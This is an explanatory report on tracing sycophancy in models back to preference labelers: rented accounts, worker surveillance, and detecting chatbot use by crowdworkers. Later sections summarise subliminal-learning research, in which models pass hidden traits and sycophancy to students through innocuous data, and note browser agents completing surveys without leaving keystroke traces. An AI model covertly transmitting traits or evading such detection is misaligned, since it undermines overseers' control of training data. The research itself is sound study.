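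A taste shared by the labelers who do the most work can look like a general human preference. Suppose five labelers supply half of the comparisons and choose the more flattering answer 80% of the time, while everyone else chooses it 50% of the time. Over the whole dataset, the flattering answer wins 65% of comparisons. An investigator with labeler IDs can quickly find the five, but without IDs the dataset looks as if people in general mildly prefer flattery. If two of the five joined in March, the rise in flattering choices that month could also be mistaken for a bad batch or the effect of a new guideline.

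Both datasets are several years old, and a project with thousands of contractors may spread its work more evenly. But paying by the task rewards people who do many tasks, and few people are qualified to judge, for example, medical questions in Italian. The work on small, specialized parts of today's datasets may well be just as concentrated.

### When one ID is several people

A labeler ID is usually a code for an account, and the person using an account can change. Two reporters for AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* went undercover in Facebook and WhatsApp groups where people trade accounts on Outlier, the Scale platform. An account from a rich country is valuable because Outlier pays according to the worker's location. The owner can sell it, or rent it to someone elsewhere and split the earnings.

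One reporter posed as an account owner and offered 40% of the earnings to anyone who would do the work. Six people in Kenya discussed the job with him. One showed the reporter a Canadian account he had used the week before, whose owner let him keep half the earnings. Another had worked on an Italian account from Nairobi, through a service that made his connection appear to come from a home in Italy, and supplied images with dates, project names and the Italian internet address.

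In those cases, Outlier's record of where the labeler lived would have been wrong. A rented account can also combine two people's judgments under one code, and one team can also hold many accounts. A man who said he managed a team of workers complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. If he was telling the truth, his team could have looked like 40 independent labelers.

The people making these claims had something to sell, and some were scammers. A reporter who tried to buy an account paid $100 and received nothing. The investigation is good evidence that a market exists, but it doesn't show what share of delivered labels comes from rented accounts. Outlier did not answer directly when asked whether it could be certain who was doing the work. It said that every contributor must pass an identity check and that it uses "real-time behavioral signals" to detect fraud. An American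 student who works for Outlier in Germany told AlgorithmWatch that the company had begun to ban far more people.

Because of this uncertainty, a sudden change in one labeler's habits is worth checking during a trace. If V-0093 starts working at different hours, labels twice as fast, and begins to favor praise, someone new may be using the account.

### Monitoring of labelers' computers

Some vendors' documents are disorganized, but vendors may also hold far more detailed records than a trace requires. Bindley (2026) reports in *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data* that contractors filed at least seven class-action lawsuits within weeks of the breach at Mercor in spring 2026. Plaintiffs allege that Mercor monitored contractors' computers and shared the resulting data with clients. Mercor says it strongly disputes "the speculative claims in these lawsuits."

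*Mercor Data Breach* has more detail, though it comes from Hausfeld, a law firm that is suing Mercor. In a complaint filed on April 21, 2026, the firm alleges that a monitoring program called Insightful captured screenshots from contractors' own devices, and that Mercor processed and kept personal data in automated scoring systems and "client-facing review tools".

If the allegations are true, some labs could have looked up information that seemed hidden from them. A screenshot might show a chatbot open next to the task, and a log might show that Nora spent 95 seconds on the poem. An investigator at a former client should ask whether the vendor's tools displayed such records, whether the records carried item numbers, and whether anyone at the lab saved a copy. A lab that could see screenshots in a vendor's tool but downloaded only the labels probably lost access to the screenshots when the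 contract ended.

Outlier faces similar accusations in Europe. *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* announces five complaints that noyb, a Vienna-based privacy group, filed against Scale on October 27, 2026. The complaints describe up to 19 trackers and the recording of keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds, according to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. Researchers at DiPLab, a Paris-based group that studies platform work, found that the recordings could be used to reconstruct a video of a whole work session.

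Scale called the claims unfounded and inaccurate, and said Outlier tells contributors about its practices and requires their consent. As of late October, no regulator had ruled (Rijo, 2026, *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*).

A video of Nora's session could show that she scrolled through both verdicts, hesitated, and clicked on B. It would not show how B became A, because the reviewer changed the label later on another computer. It also might not show which version of the guideline she had read that morning. These are two of the fields that matter most in her case, and a vendor could lack both even if it recorded every keystroke.

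Workers may find it hard to see these records. According to the complaints, Scale never answered the complainants' requests for their own data. If a vendor wrongly suspects a labeler of cheating, the labeler is often the person best placed to correct the record, but has to see it first.

### Privacy against traceability

The Mercor lawsuits are also a warning about keeping too much data. Hausfeld cites reports that the attackers took about three terabytes of video and identity documents. At a generous 200 characters per label, the eight fields for a million labels would take up about 200 megabytes, one fifteen-thousandth as much, and would not need to include faces or Social Security numbers.

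Even plain preference labels can be sensitive. Someone who compares hundreds of answers about abortion, immigration or God will reveal a good deal about their own views. The Community Alignment dataset, a collection of preference labels from 3,603 people, was therefore collected in a way that prevented anyone from tracing it to individuals. This protects the labelers from employers, governments and strangers, but if some of the labels turned out to be odd, nobody could ask the people who made them how they had understood the task.

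Much of this conflict goes away if tracing means grouping each person's labels together without identifying the person. Community Alignment counts 3,603 people, so it must have been possible at some stage to tell one labeler from another.

With pseudonymous IDs, the lab can permanently group labels by labeler. The vendor gives each labeler a random code and stores the list matching names to codes separately, with restricted access. The lab receives only the codes. It can still discover that labeler 4471 chose the more flattering answer 80% of the time, and can ask the vendor to pass on a question. Once the project is over and the likely questions have come up, the vendor can destroy the list, and the lab can still use the codes to group the labels.

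The code should be random because a code computed from, say, an email address is easy to undo. Anyone with a list of likely addresses could run the same computation on each one and look for a match.

Even under a pseudonym, a labeler might be identifiable from a few hundred judgments, some written remarks and a note that she is a nurse in a particular town. European privacy law generally still treats pseudonymized records as personal data for anyone who can link them back to people, so a vendor can't avoid requests for access or deletion just by replacing names with codes. If a worker has her data deleted, the lab may need to keep a note that the labels existed so that later investigators can explain the gap.

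It also isn't obvious how widely a code should apply. A new code for every project would give the most privacy but hide the overlap between Meta's Musen and Nova projects. A single code across all vendors would reveal that two accounts belong to the same freelancer, but companies could use it to track her between jobs or blacklist her. One code for all of a vendor's projects seems a reasonable compromise, though investigators would still sometimes count one person as two.

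Rented accounts are the hardest case because the obvious defense is to check people's faces. Outlier's workers must submit identity documents and a video of their face to a company called Persona. According to the complaints, these checks are invasive and Outlier repeats them without explanation. A trace only needs a record that, for example, the holder of code 4471 passed a check on April 14, so the vendor could delete the video afterward without ever showing it to the lab. This wouldn't satisfy someone who objects to all face scans, but it would leave much less for a thief to steal.

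### What developers make public

Journalists, regulators and outside researchers can't ask a vendor to fill in eight fields, so they depend on what developers publish. Reporting about labelers was already thin before chatbots. *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* (Geiger, Cope and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier study of machine-learning papers based on Twitter data. Of the papers that introduced a new human-labeled dataset, about 75% gave some information about who the labelers were and 55% gave the number of labelers. None reported what crowdworkers earned. When Geiger and colleagues extended the work to other disciplines, "no information" was one of the most common answers to some of their questions.

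The best recent measure of what large developers disclose is an index whose third edition came out in December 2025. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, three of which deal with data that people newly made for a model. They ask for:

- the five largest sources of that data
- the instructions that the developer gave for producing it
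- how and where the people worked, including their pay, location and labor protections

The average score in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) was just under 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. Companies tended to do badly on data acquisition, the group of 12 indicators that contains these three. Only 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier. Anthropic and Mistral had both prepared reports in 2024, but this time they left the researchers to gather the information themselves.

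Some of the fall may come from stricter scoring, since the researchers rewrote the indicators and made several harder to meet. New entrants with low scores also pulled down the average. But seven of the nine companies in both editions scored lower, with Meta down 29 points and OpenAI down 14. Wan and colleagues also found cases of companies no longer disclosing something they had disclosed before. The 2024 improvement had been less useful for tracing than it might seem, because part of the new information about data labor was companies clarifying that they used none.

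A company could score full marks on all three indicators and still give outsiders no way to trace any label. The indicators do not cover guideline versions, reviewer edits or labeler codes, and the vendor that supplied the poetry comparisons might be only the sixth largest. Publishing the instructions would still be valuable. If a developer's guideline told labelers to prefer "warm, encouraging" answers, outsiders could test whether it explained the model's flattery.

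Disclosure laws require little information about labelers. The European Union's form for summarizing training content sorts data by source, such as public datasets, crawled web pages, user data and synthetic data. It has no separate question about who labeled the data or under what instructions, so OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra could leave its vendors unnamed. California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires slightly more. Developers must post a general description of their datasets, including their sources or owners, the types of labels in them, when the developer collected the datasets and whether it bought or licensed them. A developer can provide all of this without disclosing that people chose between pairs of answers, or which vendor supplied those people.

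## Checking whether people or chatbots did the work

Even a complete record of Nora's choice between the two verdicts on the poem would not show whether she or a chatbot made the choice. An investigator needs to know which, because if the preference for flattery came from a chatbot, rewriting the guideline or retraining Nora may do little to correct it.

### Contractors removed from OpenAI projects

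The most direct evidence about commercial training work comes from three contractors on OpenAI projects whom Cox interviewed in September 2026. One reported seeing people use AI "all the time" and said it gets contractors removed faster than anything else. This person said reviewers had caught "tons" of them in a group of thousands. One contractor admitted using a chatbot for the work and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which mentioned problems with "authenticity".

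If only 2% of the contractors on a ten-thousand-person project used chatbots, that would still be 200 people. But "tons" doesn't specify a rate, and Cox reports that OpenAI declined to comment on the removals.

The contractors who review other people's work receive written instructions for catching AI use. They are not allowed to use detection tools such as GPTZero, which the instructions describe as unreliable, or any AI of their own, including Grammarly and AI translation. They look for repetitive words, punctuation typical of AI and very fast work, and should "judge the overall pattern, not one clue." They must not tell a labeler why they suspect AI, since that would make AI use easier to hide.

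Keeping the reason for a flag secret probably makes evasion harder, but it also prevents a labeler who simply writes stiffly from answering the accusation. A reviewer could still record the reason in a log that labelers don't see, which would help an investigator decide months later whether to believe the flag. In the projects' chat channels, people post examples and ask whether AI wrote them. One contractor said the answer is usually yes, but the people replying are guessing too.

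Mercor told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit chatbot use, that it invests heavily in detection, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI for a task. It did not say how it confirms this or what happens to the labels that person has already delivered, which matter more for tracing misbehavior than the removal does.

Some people avoid detection on purpose. Users in a forum thread started by Infrapink quoted a 2026 press report in which a trainer called Alice said that only "the sloppiest of users" get caught, because anyone else tells the chatbot to avoid em dashes and similar habits. A man called Bob said he had secretly used AI for his tasks on Outlier before he was promoted to a job that included catching others. He said managers wavered between light tolerance and a ban. These accounts are anonymous and second-hand, but if Bob is right, a project's records could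 list "no chatbots" under "tools allowed" for a whole year even though managers enforced the rule for only part of it.

### Chatbot text in Scale's work for Google

An older case comes from Scale's own documents, which Inc. magazine obtained and Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* describes, citing Inc.'s report. Scale's "Bulba Experts" program was supposed to have subject experts help train Google's AI, but the documents, which cover March 2023 to April 2024, describe large amounts of "spam" from contributors, including gibberish, false information and "GPT-generated thought processes".

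Former contractors said many spammers got paid, and some who were caught came back using a VPN, a service that hides a user's location. A former manager who approved contributors' work said nobody had verified the degrees that clients required. The manager also recalled Scale assigning 800 spammers to the team at once.

Scale's countermeasures were crude. It advised supervisors to check entries with ZeroGPT, an AI detector, although reviewers on OpenAI's projects are not allowed to use such tools. In memos, it also called for rejecting or removing contributors from certain countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela. Country bans exclude honest labelers along with spammers and do little to stop people who use a VPN.

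Scale said the story was full of inaccuracies and that it had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam" before delivering anything to customers. The documents and Scale's reply could both be accurate. Spam clearly entered Scale's system, but the documents Landymore describes don't show how much of it reached Google.

A vendor's filter can also mislead the lab about how the data was made. If chatbots produced 30% of a project's items and the vendor removed 90% of those, chatbot items would make up only about 4% of the delivery (3 for every 70 human ones). The lab might conclude that nearly all the labelers were honest. To judge the remaining 4%, it would need to know how many items the vendor had removed, from whom, and by what test.

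### Measured rates on crowdwork platforms

The best evidence on how often crowdworkers use chatbots comes from researchers who ran their own tasks on open crowdwork platforms. The first widely cited estimate, now mostly of historical interest, comes from *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West, 2023). The researchers paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk $1 each to condense medical abstracts to about 100 words. They collected 46 distinct summaries around June 1, 2023, and used a specially trained classifier to estimate which ones a chatbot had helped write.

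The share of summaries counted as chatbot-written depended on how sure the classifier had to be. Counting every summary with a probability above 50% gave 21 of 46, or 46%, with a 95% confidence interval of 31% to 61%. Requiring a probability of 98% gave 15, or 33%, with an interval of 20% to 45%. The intervals are wide because there were so few summaries.

A month later, in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) repeated the task on Prolific, a platform built for researchers, and again found that a chatbot had probably written about a third of the summaries. To test ways of preventing this, they then randomly split 720 workers into nine groups, one for each combination of three kinds of request and three kinds of hurdle. The table gives the estimated chatbot use in each group.

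| Request to the worker | No hurdle | Source text shown as an image | Copying and pasting disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect (asks for a summary in the worker's own words) | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct (asks the worker not to use a chatbot) | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Each figure is uncertain by roughly four to seven percentage points, so small differences between cells could be due to chance. The indirect request had no clear effect. A direct request and a hurdle together cut chatbot use by almost half, but about one summary in six still seemed to come from a chatbot.

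Quality checks would not have removed the summaries that looked chatbot-made. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, the published version of the research, reports that these summaries kept 40% of the important keywords from the original abstracts, compared with 31% for the rest. A vendor that paid bonuses for thorough summaries would have rewarded the people using chatbots.

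*A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) is the best recent comparison of platforms. In July and August 2025, the researchers gave 250 Americans a survey about drones and privacy, with multiple-choice and written questions. All participants had an approval rate above 98% on their platform. The researchers flagged anyone who copied and pasted suspiciously or admitted using AI. On the same five-minute survey, they flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk.

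Some of that gap may reflect organized fraud or carelessness. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, compared with none on Prolific, which suggests that some were working together. People who clicked at random may also have reported using AI by chance.

Changes to the survey seemed to matter much less. On Prolific, 2% of participants were flagged in a ten-minute version, and none were flagged in a version that asked people to agree not to use AI. With about 50 people per group, neither result is clearly different from 8%. So where a vendor finds its labelers may matter more than what its guideline says about chatbots.

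Another much-quoted figure, 44%, is a share of researchers, not of workers. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology, between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers through crowdsourcing, 44 had noticed chatbot use in their data. Among researchers with more than five years' experience of crowdsourcing, 60% had noticed it. A researcher who had seen one suspicious answer among thousands would count. Researchers worried about the problem were also more likely to respond, while others may have received chatbot answers without noticing.

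None of these studies measured a frontier lab's vendor, so neither 8% nor 84% is a sound estimate for Mercor or Scale. Labelers who work for weeks on a well-paid project have more to lose than someone earning $1.25 for a survey, and reviewers often check their work. But they also have more time to get tired and to learn what reviewers notice. The studies also flagged people mainly by how they produced written answers, while a preference label may be a single click.

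### Paste and keystroke logs

The easiest way for a labeler to get a chatbot's text into the task page is to copy and paste it. A script on the page can record when the labeler copies, pastes, types or switches to another tab.

A single paste is weak evidence that someone used a chatbot. In Xu and Malkin's study, about 31% of participants copied or pasted something when the page allowed it. The researchers used two stricter rules. They flagged anyone who copied at least ten words of the survey and also pasted in at least ten words from outside. They also flagged anyone who pasted at least once for every written question, which would catch people who had shown a chatbot a screenshot of the survey. The pasted text can also be evidence. One participant pasted "Ask ChatGPT", a label from ChatGPT's interface, and deleted it before submitting, so it was in the log but would not have appeared in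 the final answer.

These rules fail if the labeler reads a chatbot's answer on a phone and retypes it. They can also flag honest people who write in another program. Tab switches are even weaker evidence, since people leave a page for many reasons. Suspected chatbot users made nearly the same number of mouse clicks as everyone else.

Browser agents, AI systems that operate web pages by themselves, are a newer problem. Xu and Malkin saw no sign that their participants had used one in mid-2025, but in February 2026 they ran three agents through versions of the survey 270 times. Gemini refused every time. Perplexity's agent pasted its answers, so its use could be detected from the log. Claude's agent sometimes refused, but when it filled in the survey, the log showed no paste or keyboard events. A long answer with no recorded keystrokes is suspicious, but researchers will notice it only if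 they check for missing events.

Bob said that Outlier used a program called Hubstaff to take screenshots at random times, and that he searched them for chatbots. If the program takes one screenshot every ten minutes and a labeler opens a chatbot for 20 seconds in each interval, each screenshot has a 1 in 30 chance of showing it. Over ten hours of such work, the chance that at least one screenshot shows the chatbot is about 87%. Screenshots can therefore expose a labeler who regularly uses a chatbot, but they will miss the great majority of the individual items done with one, and they never show a chatbot on a phone.

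Speed is a poor guide to whether someone used a chatbot, although it is one of the signs researchers use most. In a survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 28 of the 44 researchers who had noticed chatbot use said that unusually fast work was a clue. In the 2023 prevention experiment, people who admitted using a chatbot finished 22% faster. But in Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected users took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else, though the difference could be due to chance. The 95 seconds Nora spent on the poem are not evidence for or against chatbot use.

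### Trained classifiers

A classifier learns from texts of known origin and then estimates the probability that a new text came from a chatbot. Veselovsky and colleagues had nearly ideal training material because an earlier project had collected human summaries of the same medical abstracts before ChatGPT existed. They generated the chatbot examples by giving ChatGPT the same instructions as the workers. Their classifier was correct about 97% of the time on summaries of abstracts it had not seen in training. GPTZero, a general-purpose detector, identified only six of ten ChatGPT summaries.

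The researchers also checked the classifier against the paste logs, which it had not used. Workers had typed five of the 46 summaries without pasting anything, and at the stricter threshold the classifier labeled all five as human. In the first study on Prolific, it flagged 55% of the summaries whose authors had pasted text and 9% of the others. The agreement between these two separate kinds of evidence is reassuring, although neither proves whether a person or a chatbot wrote a given summary.

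A vendor starting a project today would struggle to repeat this. It has no pre-chatbot answers to the same prompts, so it would need to pay some people to write examples under supervision. It also doesn't know which chatbot its labelers will use or how they will prompt it, and both can change within weeks. The ban on OpenAI's reviewers using detectors makes sense for general-purpose tools. A classifier that a lab builds for one project and keeps testing might do better, but it would need constant upkeep.

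### Human reviewers

Reviewers can notice things that software might miss, such as a nurse who describes her ward in promotional language. In Xu and Malkin's study, two people independently rated how likely each participant was to have used a chatbot. They agreed fairly well, and the other evidence also pointed to a chatbot for 80% of the participants they suspected. But they cleared 11 people whom the pasting and self-report rules had flagged, and suspected six whom those rules had not flagged.

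The raters mostly overlooked chatbot answers on Mechanical Turk and mostly suspected honest people on Prolific, where the answers were generally better. This should worry vendors who hire professionals, because a tired reviewer may take a lawyer's polished, orderly paragraphs as a sign of AI when they are what the client paid for. Anyone who follows Alice's advice will also seem more human than some people who do the work themselves.

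Researchers also disagree about what to do when they find chatbot answers. Of the 44 who had noticed chatbot use, 57% removed the answers, 27% kept some with a warning label and 14% kept some without any special treatment (some did more than one). A lab that buys from several vendors could receive data handled in all of these ways. If one vendor's data contains more flattery, the cause could be the answers the vendor removed rather than its labelers' taste.

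### Trap questions

Chatbots now easily pass ordinary attention checks, such as an instruction to pick the third option or a question about a fact in the paragraph above. Open questions about trivial things can work better because people and chatbots tend to answer them differently.

Xu and Malkin asked participants whom they would like to have dinner with. Of 46 suspected chatbot users, 16 chose a scientist or technologist, such as Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci. Only one of the roughly 150 others did. The others more often named a relative, a friend or a performer. When asked the shape of a red ball, most suspected users called it a sphere or spherical, while most others called it round or a circle.

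These answers are clues about groups, so a labeler should not lose her job for saying she would like to meet Turing, as some people really would. The questions also stop working once people know about them, which might take only a day on a project where thousands of people share chat channels. Some researchers hide instructions in white text that only a chatbot will read, but Xu and Malkin did not test this.

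Surprisingly, suspected chatbot users did worse than other people on the easy comprehension question, with 67% answering correctly compared with 91%. Xu and Malkin suggest that these people used a chatbot for the written questions and clicked carelessly through the multiple-choice ones. If so, one person's work can contain both chatbot text and careless human choices.

Asking people directly is easy and catches a few. In the 2023 prevention experiment, 11 of the 31 workers with the clearest signs of chatbot use admitted it. Of the other 689, 31 also admitted it, though those signs had missed them. Xu and Malkin promised workers on Prolific that their answers would not affect their pay, but none admitted it. A labeler who risks losing a job at Mercor has even less reason to admit it.

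### Blocking pasting

Another approach is to disable copying and pasting on the task page. Xu and Malkin tried this with 51 people on Mechanical Turk and estimated that at least 27.5% may have used a chatbot anyway. That is far below the 83.7% they had flagged earlier on Mechanical Turk, but they had to use a different method because pasting had been their main evidence of chatbot use.

The answers did not improve much. About 29% of participants answered open questions with things like "yes" or gave unrelated replies, such as "traffic jam" when asked about rules for combining data. Another 14% left no keystroke data, so they may have switched off the script. One person answered the dinner question with 72 words about Ada Lovelace, including the phrase "poetic curiosity".

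A vendor has to choose between making chatbot use harder and keeping the evidence of it. If it blocks pasting in May, flagged items will fall that month even if labelers use chatbots as much as before, because retyped answers leave no paste events. If flattery in the labels starts to rise at the same time, an investigator who doesn't know about the block could easily conclude that labelers had stopped using chatbots by then.

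### How much to trust a flag

A detector can be right most of the time and still be wrong about many of the people it flags. Take one that catches 90% of chatbot items and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. The result depends on how common chatbot use is:

| Out of 1,000 items | If chatbots did 10% | If chatbots did 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot items flagged | 90 of 100 | 18 of 20 |
| Human items flagged | 45 of 900 | 49 of 980 |
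| Share of flagged items that are human work | 33% | 73% |

With 10% chatbot use, one flagged item in three is human work. With 2%, nearly three in four are. The detector is the same in both cases, but there are so many more human items that even a small error rate produces many false alarms. In general,

share of flags that are wrong = f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + dp]

where p is the share of items that chatbots did, d is the share of those that the detector catches, and f is the share of human items it flags by mistake.

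Stricter hiring therefore makes flags less reliable. If a vendor cuts chatbot use from 10% to 2% and leaves its detector unchanged, most of its accusations will become false. The "mistakenly banned" list that Ticong described shows that wrongful bans happen. Bans also don't always remove guilty people, who can buy another account on the black market that AlgorithmWatch investigated.

Flags become much more useful when an investigator can group them by labeler. In 200 items, an honest labeler would have about 10 false flags, while someone who used a chatbot for half of the work would have about 95 flags. An honest labeler would almost never get that many by chance, so a lab with labeler IDs can find heavy users even with a mediocre detector. The calculation assumes the errors are independent, though. If the detector consistently mistakes one honest person's writing style for a chatbot's, it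 may flag her 95 times too. Checking a second kind of evidence, such as paste logs, before discarding her labels is a good safeguard.

Investigators can also estimate how many items came from chatbots without knowing which ones. If q is the share of all items that the detector flags, then

p = (q − f) / (d − f)

In the first column of the table, the detector flags 135 of 1,000 items, so q is 0.135 and p is (0.135 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 10%. Veselovsky and colleagues applied a similar correction to their first study on Prolific, and it raised their estimate only from 33.3% to 35.4%.

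Investigators often need that to trace misbehavior, since they want to know whether one vendor's labelers used chatbots more than another's. But the correction can fail when the detector makes more mistakes with one labeler pool than another. If the detector has a false alarm rate of 12% on a pool of honest people who write formally, and the investigator assumes 5%, the formula will give an estimate that chatbots did about 8% of their work. The investigator might then blame that pool for the model's flattery. To avoid this, a lab could measure the false alarm rate separately for each pool, using a few hundred items written under supervision.

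### Detecting chatbot choices

Preference labels are much harder for a detector to check, because "A over B" has no writing style to analyze. The usual paste rules also fail, because a labeler who copies both verdicts on the poem into a chatbot only has to remember a letter and doesn't need to paste anything back. The log will show that she copied something, but she might have been looking up a word.

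Some projects, such as Project Lily, ask labelers to explain their choices, and reviewers can check the explanations for signs of AI. But Nora might choose the critical verdict herself and have a chatbot write the explanation, or she might take the chatbot's choice and explain it in her own words. A flag on the explanation is therefore only indirect evidence of who or what made the choice, and the reward model is trained on the choice.

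Xu and Malkin found that suspected chatbot users answered six of nine multiple-choice questions about drones and privacy differently from everyone else. These users were, for example, more comfortable with a drone capturing their image in private places such as bedrooms. The researchers could not tell whether the answers reflected a chatbot's opinions or careless clicking.

A more promising test compares many choices at once. The lab can give the same pairs of responses to the chatbots that labelers are most likely to use and count how often each labeler agrees with them. If most labelers match a chatbot 70% of the time, an ordinary labeler's rate over 200 pairs should be within about six points of that, so someone who matches it 95% of the time stands out. The comparison should use the same pairs for everyone, because people who work on easy questions will agree with a chatbot more often.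 The test will miss anyone who asks a chatbot only about the hard cases, which may be where human judgment matters most.

Checks for chatbot use would not catch bad labels that people make themselves. A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox about choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one, and said it felt like "getting paid to make AI worse." The contractor doubted that this made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating answers too. This is one anonymous person's account, and Cox does not connect it to any particular model.

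The vendor can plant comparisons with a clear winner, such as a correct and an incorrect answer about the capital of France. These can expose random clicking and sabotage, but a good score doesn't show that a person did the work, because people who use chatbots will pass easily. Out of 20 planted pairs, a careful labeler might get 19 right, a random clicker about 10, and a determined saboteur almost none. A saboteur who recognizes the planted pairs can also pass, which is a reason to make them look like ordinary tasks.

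The planted pairs should have right answers that depend on facts rather than taste. If a vendor counted the gushing verdict on the poem as the right answer, Nora, who preferred the critical one, would look like a saboteur. If the vendor then removed her and everyone who agreed with her, the remaining labelers would be those who like flattery.

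## What chatbot-made feedback does to the model and the trace

An investigator might estimate that chatbots did a tenth of one vendor's work. Whether that explains the model's flattery depends partly on what the labelers used the chatbots for.

### Polishing, writing and choosing

Nora might write a demonstration herself and ask a chatbot to polish the wording. If her draft tells a user that his poem contains two clichés, the training text expresses her judgment in the chatbot's words. Her judgment and the chatbot's wording can be hard to separate, because the chatbot might soften her criticism by changing "two clichés" to "a couple of phrases that could shine even more".

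If the chatbot writes the whole demonstration, Nora contributes only the decision to submit it. Training then pushes the new model toward the chatbot's tone, mistakes, and opinion of the poem.

If Nora asks the chatbot to choose between two answers, only the choice "A over B" enters the training data, with none of the chatbot's text. The reward model still learns from that choice as if it were Nora's. When an investigator asks about the choice months later, Nora can only guess why the chatbot picked A, though she could explain a verdict she had written herself and asked the chatbot to polish.

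### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A chatbot's text can also pass on traits that nobody would notice by reading it. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They gave a "teacher" model a system prompt (standing instructions that come before a conversation) telling it to love owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They then took the same starting model without that prompt, the "student", and trained it on the numbers alone. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that the student chose owls as its favorite animal 48 percentage points more often than before the training.

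The effect has held up in replication, though unevenly. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with animals, actors and politicians. A student trained on the output of a teacher prompted to love Trump named Trump in about 78% of answers, compared with 0.06% for a student whose teacher had no such prompt. But some students became less likely to name their teacher's favorite animal, and one model, Ministral 8B, showed almost no effect. Inspecting the data would not have helped much, since a simple classifier trained to tell a panda-loving teacher's numbers from ordinary ones did barely better than chance.

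In the experiment closest to polishing, Gisler and colleagues had animal-loving versions of GPT-4.1 nano paraphrase sentences unrelated to animals, and discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning. Training GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 paraphrases from the dolphin-loving version raised its preference for dolphins by 19 points. The gain was 11 points for eagles but only two or three for wolves and elephants, with no clear effect for owls. Even paraphrases of insults, such as a sentence calling dolphins "vicious bullies", raised the preference for dolphins by 18 points. So if Nora has a chatbot polish a blunt review, the bluntness may not cancel out the chatbot's own tendencies.

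A model's choices between responses can pass on a trait too. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026), Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues had a neutral student model write five number sequences for each prompt. A judge model prompted to love cats then determined the best and worst sequences. Training on these pairs increased the student's preference for cats, and swapping the labels reduced it. However, this method was more sensitive than having a labeler paste in a chatbot's verdict, because the researchers calculated how much the cat prompt changed each sequence's probability.

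The effect seems weaker in ordinary reinforcement learning, where a judge only scores the student's answers. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) tested 48 combinations of student, judge, task and animal, and found reliable transfer in 17. The shifts were small, and they detected none when the judge came from a different model family.

### Why a shared base matters

Subliminal learning through numbers is strongest when teacher and student start from the same base model. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) also found weak transfer between different base models, although Cloud and colleagues had thought a shared base was required.

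*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. The prompt to love owls shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student with the same internal structure can match those numbers by learning the same shift, which also gives it the preference for owls. In a model with a different structure, the corresponding shift helps less in predicting the numbers.

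*Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) discusses datasets of everyday prose answers that carried a bias between model families such as Gemma and GPT, even after filters had removed explicit mentions of it. These answers appear to contain real hints about the bias. People and AI judges can often spot the hints, and simple software that compares word meanings could identify the bias's topic.

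Researchers have disagreed about how fragile the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) blamed LoRA, a training method that saves compute by adjusting a small add-on instead of the whole model. When they trained the whole model, the effect disappeared. Feng and colleagues found the same contrast when they trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that favored cats. A student named the cat as its favorite animal 3% of the time when the whole model was trained, and 87% of the time when only the smallest add-on was. But they also found that training the whole model can pass on the trait if the dataset is far larger, so it doesn't guarantee safety for a lab with a lot of data.

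The system prompt can also affect how often an inherited trait appears. In one of the tests by Nief and colleagues, a student named the wolf in about 50% of answers under the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% with no system prompt. An investigator who tests a model under the wrong prompt could miss an inherited trait.

### When labelers use the lab's own chatbot

These results matter most when contractors use a lab's current chatbot to produce training data for its next model, because the two may share a base model. Suppose the current chatbot flatters users, and labelers have it polish demonstrations about tax forms and train timetables. An investigator who searches those demonstrations for compliments may find none, but the next model could still pick up some of the flattery from them, and removing the demonstrations about poems would not prevent this.

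No published case shows this happening through vendor data. Cox does not report which chatbots were used by the contractors who were removed from OpenAI projects. A lab's next model may well be built on a new base model. The experiments also used teachers with exaggerated traits and trained students only on the teacher's output. A vendor's delivery mixes the work of many people and perhaps several chatbots, which would probably weaken any one chatbot's influence.

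Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) describe one promising tool for investigating such a transfer in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*. They search for the system prompt that would make a dataset most probable under the original model. When the data were numbers generated by teacher models that favored a particular animal, 18 of the 20 recovered prompts named the right animal. They also selected pairs from a real preference dataset that made models sycophantic, and recovered prompts describing the sycophancy, even when the affected model differed from the one used to select the pairs. It is less clear what the method would find in text that a labeler took from a chatbot, since the chatbot's flattery may come from its training rather than from a prompt.

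### Habits that look like a labeler pool's taste

A chatbot that chooses between answers also has ordinary biases, which are easier to measure. Researchers have studied them closely because developers often use language models as judges.

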